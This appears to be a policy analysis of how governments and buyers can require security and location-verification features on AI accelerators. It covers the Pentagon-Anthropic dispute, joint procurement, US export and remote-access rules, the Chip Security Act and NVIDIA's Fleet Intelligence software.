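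### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows what can happen when a very large buyer insists on a term that a supplier refuses. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

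Anthropic kept its terms. In May, Epoch AI described rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue and funding, and in November the company went public at $83 a share. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 but fell to about $88 before trading opened the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The supplier's test would have predicted Anthropic's refusal, because the company had little revenue to lose directly and cared a great deal about the disputed terms. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports, citing the company's prospectus, that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue.

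But the case is weak evidence of how suppliers would respond to a hardware clause. Demand for AI was growing so fast that Anthropic might have grown even more without the dispute. The publicity may have attracted some customers and put off others. The company also warned investors that the president's order and the designation could cause material losses, so the full effect may not have appeared yet.

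The disputed term also differed from a security requirement. Accepting it would have meant giving up limits that Anthropic considered a matter of principle, whereas confidential computing would help protect the company's own model weights. A supplier might well refuse a term like that but accept a confidential computing requirement from the same buyer.

The Pentagon also weakened its own threat. According to Freedom Bunker, it kept using Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. A buyer has less leverage when it visibly needs the product it is threatening to reject. Before announcing a strict clause, a ministry should find a second supplier or decide that it can manage without the service.

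The 2018 law behind the designation, described in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), lets an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts that use the supplier's product for the agency's work. The supplier can therefore lose sales to defence contractors as well as to the agency. In the test above, *R* should include the sales to contractors, which could give the supplier a much stronger reason to meet a hardware demand than the agency's own budget would alone.

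Litigation continues. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that a separate designation violated the First Amendment. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's support for AI regulation.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. The September ruling was still in force on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A US agency would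 be unwise to build a hardware policy on this exclusion power until the court decides.

### Buying together

Small buyers can gain leverage over suppliers by adopting a common standard or by buying jointly. A common standard is much easier to arrange. Suppose ten ministries in different countries each plan to spend £5 million. At a 50% margin, each contract earns the supplier £2.5 million, which is too little to pay for a £10 million certification. If all ten ministries accept the same certificate, the supplier can earn £25 million and pay for certification only once. The ministries don't have to pool their money or buy at the same time, but the supplier needs some confidence that they will buy.

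The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could serve as a common procurement standard. According to Tech Policy Press, it has four sovereignty tiers with different requirements for European ownership and location. If the EU added attestation to one of the stricter tiers, public buyers across the EU could ask suppliers for the same evidence.

Buyers need to pool their purchases to commission new hardware. To recover £500 million spent on designing a chip, a maker needs £1 billion of sales at a 50% margin. That equals five contracts the size of the British one, excluding tax, or ten if only half of each contract's value reaches the chip maker. If the buyers want two competing makers, they need to promise roughly twice as much, because each maker has to pay for its own design.

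Brookings proposes a scheme on this scale for Europe, Japan and South Korea, in which participating governments would commit a defined share of their purchasing in certain categories for a defined period and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. EU public authorities alone buy goods, services and works worth roughly €2 trillion a year. The £1 billion for a chip design is less than 0.1% of that, although most of the €2 trillion is spent on things other than computing.

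The proposal mainly argues that firm orders can partly replace a subsidy. A company with a binding contract can borrow against it and invest before the wider market exists, as Airbus did with its first customers. Governments would also redirect money they already plan to spend, which is politically easier than raising new funds. The same reasoning would support a joint order for secure accelerator enclosures, though this would extend the proposal beyond its main concerns, which are industrial AI and independence from American and Chinese suppliers.

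Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project to build shared data and cloud infrastructure. Gaia-X spent years on standards and pilot projects, but it had little capital and no product that a single party was responsible for. It never produced a European competitor to the large American cloud companies. A coalition for accelerator security would need one body to sign the contract, run the acceptance test and pay on delivery.

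Procurement law limits how far the members can favour one another, and Brookings suggests relying on security exceptions and on requirements for performance instead of nationality. European governments also compete over which country will host the computing and whose companies will benefit. A member has a reason to leave if it can get chips sooner that way, so Brookings would reserve shared facilities for members that keep contributing.

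Even a united group of buyers would still depend on the United States. Noetra, the Japanese AI project that Brookings proposes building on, plans to use about 27,500 NVIDIA accelerators, and Washington could respond to the coalition by attaching conditions to licences for advanced chips. Brookings recommends preparing for this by stockpiling accelerators and using software that can move between suppliers. Both measures would also make a joint buyer's threat to reject an unprotected product more credible.

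## How control of the chip supply chain changes the result

A coalition of buyers would still depend on the US government because American companies design the accelerators the coalition wants. Chip design is a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that others cannot readily do without them. A government with authority over a chokepoint can attach a condition to every sale, wherever the chip ends up, even if that government buys and hosts no AI computing.

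Control of the chip supply chain matters most for features that nobody sells yet, because the maker can spread the design cost over every chip instead of recovering it all from one buyer's contract. If the law required a feature in every accelerator and the maker sold five million a year, a £500 million design would cost £100 per chip in the first year, compared with a price of tens of thousands of pounds for a leading accelerator.

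The extra circuits need not take up much of the chip either. Ansari describes a proposal to spread 10,000 small security blocks across an accelerator, each of which would check for a valid licence and count down a usage allowance. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. Nobody has built such a chip, so the main burden is the time needed to develop one.

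### How close each country is to the chip

| Step | Main country | Influence over security features | How it would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Designers choose the circuits, sign the firmware and vouch for each chip's identity | Directly, through its own companies |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | TSMC makes the circuits that designers send it, and could refuse a design | Through the designer, who must build the feature and keep it working |
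| Memory | South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that accelerators need, but it does not control their firmware | By withholding memory from designers who refuse |
| Lithography | Netherlands | ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and has no part in the chip's design | Through the factory, which must then press the designer |

A designer can also change chips that it has already sold, by issuing new firmware. None of the other three can do that.

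The Netherlands is the furthest removed from chip design. To get location verification into accelerators, it would have to license ASML's machines only to factories that promised to include it in every accelerator they made. It would then have to check designs that belong to the factories' customers. The Dutch government can block sales, and has refused to license ASML's most advanced machines for China since 2019, but dictating what a factory's customers put in their chips is much harder. Machines already installed run for many years, and the remaining leverage over them comes from repairs and spare parts.

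US export controls also reach the other three steps, because the United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of American technology, and chip factories everywhere use American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, extended this claim in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory.

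Since November 2026, a factory in any country has also needed an American licence to ship certain advanced chips unless the chips' designer has "approved" or "authorised" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption. The US government uses the list of approved and authorised designers to keep chips from China. In principle it could also approve only designers whose chips support attestation, and Taiwanese factories would then have to refuse orders from other designers.

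Congress is considering similar pressure on equipment makers. Under the Match Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then apply US controls abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that an earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools, but a late change would let them do so with American permission.

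### The American rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced accelerator could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19, 2026, even though the Bureau is accepting comments until January.

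A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its accelerators are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a total processing performance of roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the rounder figure of 750.

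About 330 of NVIDIA's newer B200s would reach the same threshold. A host writing its own rule could use the same measure, because a limit of 1,000 accelerators allows more computing with each new generation of chips.

The threshold is low. A customer could reach it with about one megawatt of power, so a meter on a large hall would not pick it out. The rule therefore relies on customer checks:

- The supplier must obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers' ownership and control. If the data centre won't provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
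- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot escape by splitting a customer's work between sites.
- The rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company.
- If a data centre takes on a restricted customer after the chips arrive, it needs a licence then. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one.

Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, subject to reporting.

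The rule also requires licences for advanced accelerators sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or ultimate parent. Exporters must list each exempt transaction in monthly reports to the Bureau. These reports include the parties, end users, products, quantities and dates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

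American penalties are severe enough for operators to take seriously. A civil fine can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater (Mondaq, 2026). For 760 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each, the maximum fine would be about $46 million. The Bureau can also cut a company off from American technology, which would leave a data centre without its next generation of chips.

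None of this requires confidential computing or any other security feature in the chip. The rule also removes an earlier American scheme that linked exports to data-centre security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres apply for trusted status, so that they could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In January 2025 the Biden administration built this into a worldwide system, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). It divided countries into tiers, capped most countries' imports, and let approved operators exceed the caps if they met security standards such as FedRAMP's high-impact level.

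That applied the bargain behind Special Compute Zones to exports, with chips in place of land and permits. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it along with the data-centre authorisation. Individual deals still include security terms. Mondaq notes that the May 2025 agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia included strict security and reporting requirements for selected users.

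The new rule may also face a legal challenge. The Bureau previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and it supported a bill to give it authority to regulate such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, one of the chip bills now attached to the annual defence act, also covers remote access, so Congress may soon remove the doubt about the Bureau's authority.

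### Location verification in the defence bill

The Chip Security Act is the closest the United States has come to requiring a monitoring feature on exported accelerators. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip sent abroad within a year of enactment (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

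Commerce could choose the mechanism, but only from techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and location signals from the chip. A company's statement is only a letter, so it gives much less assurance than a timed reply from the chip. A reply that reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, for example, is too fast to have come from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away.

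Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring that audits come at short notice and check a random sample.

The bill would also make chip makers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

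As of December 4, 2026, the act was not yet law. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the final defence package, with minimal changes. Congressional leaders were expected to release the text within days, and both houses still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so enactment is likely.

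The chip industry's main objection has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking.

On November 30, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out accelerators would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server sends data from the accelerators to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. On the two newest generations of accelerators, the software also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Customers can then show American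 auditors which chips they have and where.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 accelerators and that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites. The company has given no start date and no penalty for refusing. Even so, a single chip designer has made this kind of monitoring a condition of sale abroad, where most host governments would need a new law to require it.

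### What a host can still add

A host's own demands may reinforce the American ones. When the Bureau reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it considers how effective that country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates. A register of accelerators, with serial numbers and inspections, could therefore help local data centres obtain chips, which would give operators a reason to want the register even if they might otherwise have resisted it as a cost.

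Malaysia can enforce little without such records. On December 1 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials did not know who was importing advanced NVIDIA chips and had asked Washington to "give us a list", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Exporters must now send the Bureau monthly reports that contain some of this information. But American law generally keeps licensing information confidential unless disclosure serves the national interest, so Malaysia may not get it.

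A host can ask the operator instead. A licence could include a short condition like this one, which is an example and not existing law:

> An operator that gives a chip maker or a foreign government evidence of an accelerator's identity or location shall give the regulator the same evidence within [seven] days.

If Malaysia's planned disclosure law accepted the American location test, operators would also avoid paying for two systems that establish the same fact. The regulator should still count a sample of chips itself, because otherwise it would depend entirely on software that NVIDIA wrote and data that NVIDIA collects.

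Confidential computing is harder to reconcile with the American rule. An operator can check who owns a customer whose work is encrypted, but it cannot see whether that customer is training a model for a Chinese company. Katten advises operators to have customers state how they will use the chips. A host that requires confidential mode should make those statements compulsory. It should also test confidential mode and Fleet Intelligence together before requiring both, because confidential mode limits what remote-management software can read.

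A host country will find it hardest to require a feature that the chip's designer doesn't want. NVIDIA's accelerators run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so the host cannot add its own location check or remove NVIDIA's. It also cannot replace the factory-installed keys that every attestation relies on. The host can install a meter beside the chip, but it needs the designer's consent, and perhaps the US government's, to change anything inside the chip.

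Malaysia can still set conditions, as long as operators can meet both those and the American ones. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* reports that Johari has told operators they must follow American rules if they want American accelerators. His government has ordered operators across 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with seven companies that Washington blacklisted in November. Requiring a power meter or a register would be compatible with the American rules, but banning operators from sending data about accelerators to NVIDIA probably would not, because they would risk losing their supply.

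Malaysia also has a lot to lose from a dispute. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB Bank estimates that the American restrictions could, in the worst case, cut Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

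Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepts an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but he refuses any term that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His refusal concerns factories and investment, so it doesn't show that Malaysia could resist a condition on the accelerators in its data centres, because it has no other supplier of comparable chips.

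### When buyers refuse chips that report on themselves

Buyers can also use their position to block hardware monitoring. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

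NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in shutdown function would be a gift to hackers. He distinguished such functions from optional software under the user's control, like the feature that finds a lost phone.

China has used the same powers as any other buyer or host of chips, but to exclude foreign chips instead of adding features to them. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had discouraged companies from using NVIDIA's H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip made for China. In November, according to Reuters, the government told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips,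 and projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

It is hard to tell how much the fear of monitoring mattered, because China also wants to build up its own chip industry, and a security allegation is a convenient reason to favour local suppliers. The refusal also did not cover every chip. Eastland reports that NVIDIA still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, although it had stopped selling the H200, the most powerful chip Washington allowed it to sell there.

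A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions on those H200 sales. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory had to examine every shipment before export. A government could use the same laboratory check to confirm a security feature on exported accelerators.

Reber's distinction has also become harder to maintain. Fleet Intelligence is visible software, not a hidden backdoor, but it will no longer be optional for the cloud companies NVIDIA has in mind. A careful buyer elsewhere could reasonably ask what else the software might do after an update.

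A drafter can address part of this concern by stating what the mechanism must not do. A rule could allow a chip to sign a location challenge but forbid any remote command that stops the chip, and it could require the maker to publish the program's code. These terms might satisfy a hospital in Brazil, but they are unlikely to satisfy a rival state, which would still have to trust firmware that is signed by an American company and subject to American law.

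### What each kind of country can require

| Position | Example | What it can realistically require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and a chokepoint | United States | Confidential mode, meters and registers at home; location verification on exported chips; new security circuits after several years of development | Foreign buyers may look for other chips |
| Hosting only | Malaysia | Registers, meters, inspections, and features that the chips already have | The designer controls firmware and keys, and Washington can restrict supply |
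| A chokepoint only | Netherlands | A say in what allies jointly demand, backed by the threat to withhold machines | It cannot write or check the feature itself |
| Neither | Most countries | Confidential mode and attestation for the computing that its own public bodies buy | It must choose from products already on sale |

The United States has by far the strongest position, but it has used that position mainly to control where chips go and who rents them. It could also require operators to use confidential mode in large American data centres, where three-quarters of recent capacity has gone, but no current federal law does so.

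Taiwan and South Korea are better placed than the Netherlands, because each could hold back a part that goes into every accelerator. Acting alone would still be risky, because their companies earn much of their income from American designers and both countries depend on the United States for defence. They are more likely to influence the outcome by agreeing a common requirement with Washington.

China fits none of the four rows well. It hosts about a tenth of the capacity added since 2022 and has its own accelerator designers, so it could order them to add security features to their chips. Foreign buyers would have the same doubts about those features that China has about NVIDIA's.

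### How long the chokepoint may last

Ansari argues that governments have limited time, because chip manufacturing will not stay this concentrated and the most useful mechanisms take years to build. An on-chip metering programme that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, based on the development and deployment times Ansari cites.

Competition among American designers does not shorten that time. Google, Amazon and AMD offer alternatives to NVIDIA, but they are subject to the same US laws and rely heavily on TSMC. The chokepoint weakens only when a buyer can get good accelerators without American designs or equipment.

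China is the country most likely to manage that. Huawei already sells accelerators to Chinese data centres, though its supply has depended on less advanced factories and scarce high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of the type of lithography machine that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for that was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Large-scale production would take longer, and the Match Act is meant to delay it.

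Suppose that competitive Chinese accelerators reach world markets at the end of 2030, four years from now, and that operators replace a quarter of their chips each year. A location feature that first ships in one year would be in 75% of accelerators by the end of 2030. Metering that took 18 months to develop would be in about 63%, and metering that took four years would be in none. The real shares would be higher for any feature that ships before then, because the total number of chips is growing, and higher still if a firmware update can add the feature to older chips.

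The chokepoint already gives the United States much less leverage in China. Conditions of sale affect only the chips that American companies still sell there, and NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Chinese data centres will increasingly run on chips that the United States cannot require to include a location check or a meter. For such features, the chokepoint now matters mainly in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which still buy American accelerators but could switch to Chinese ones if the conditions became too onerous.
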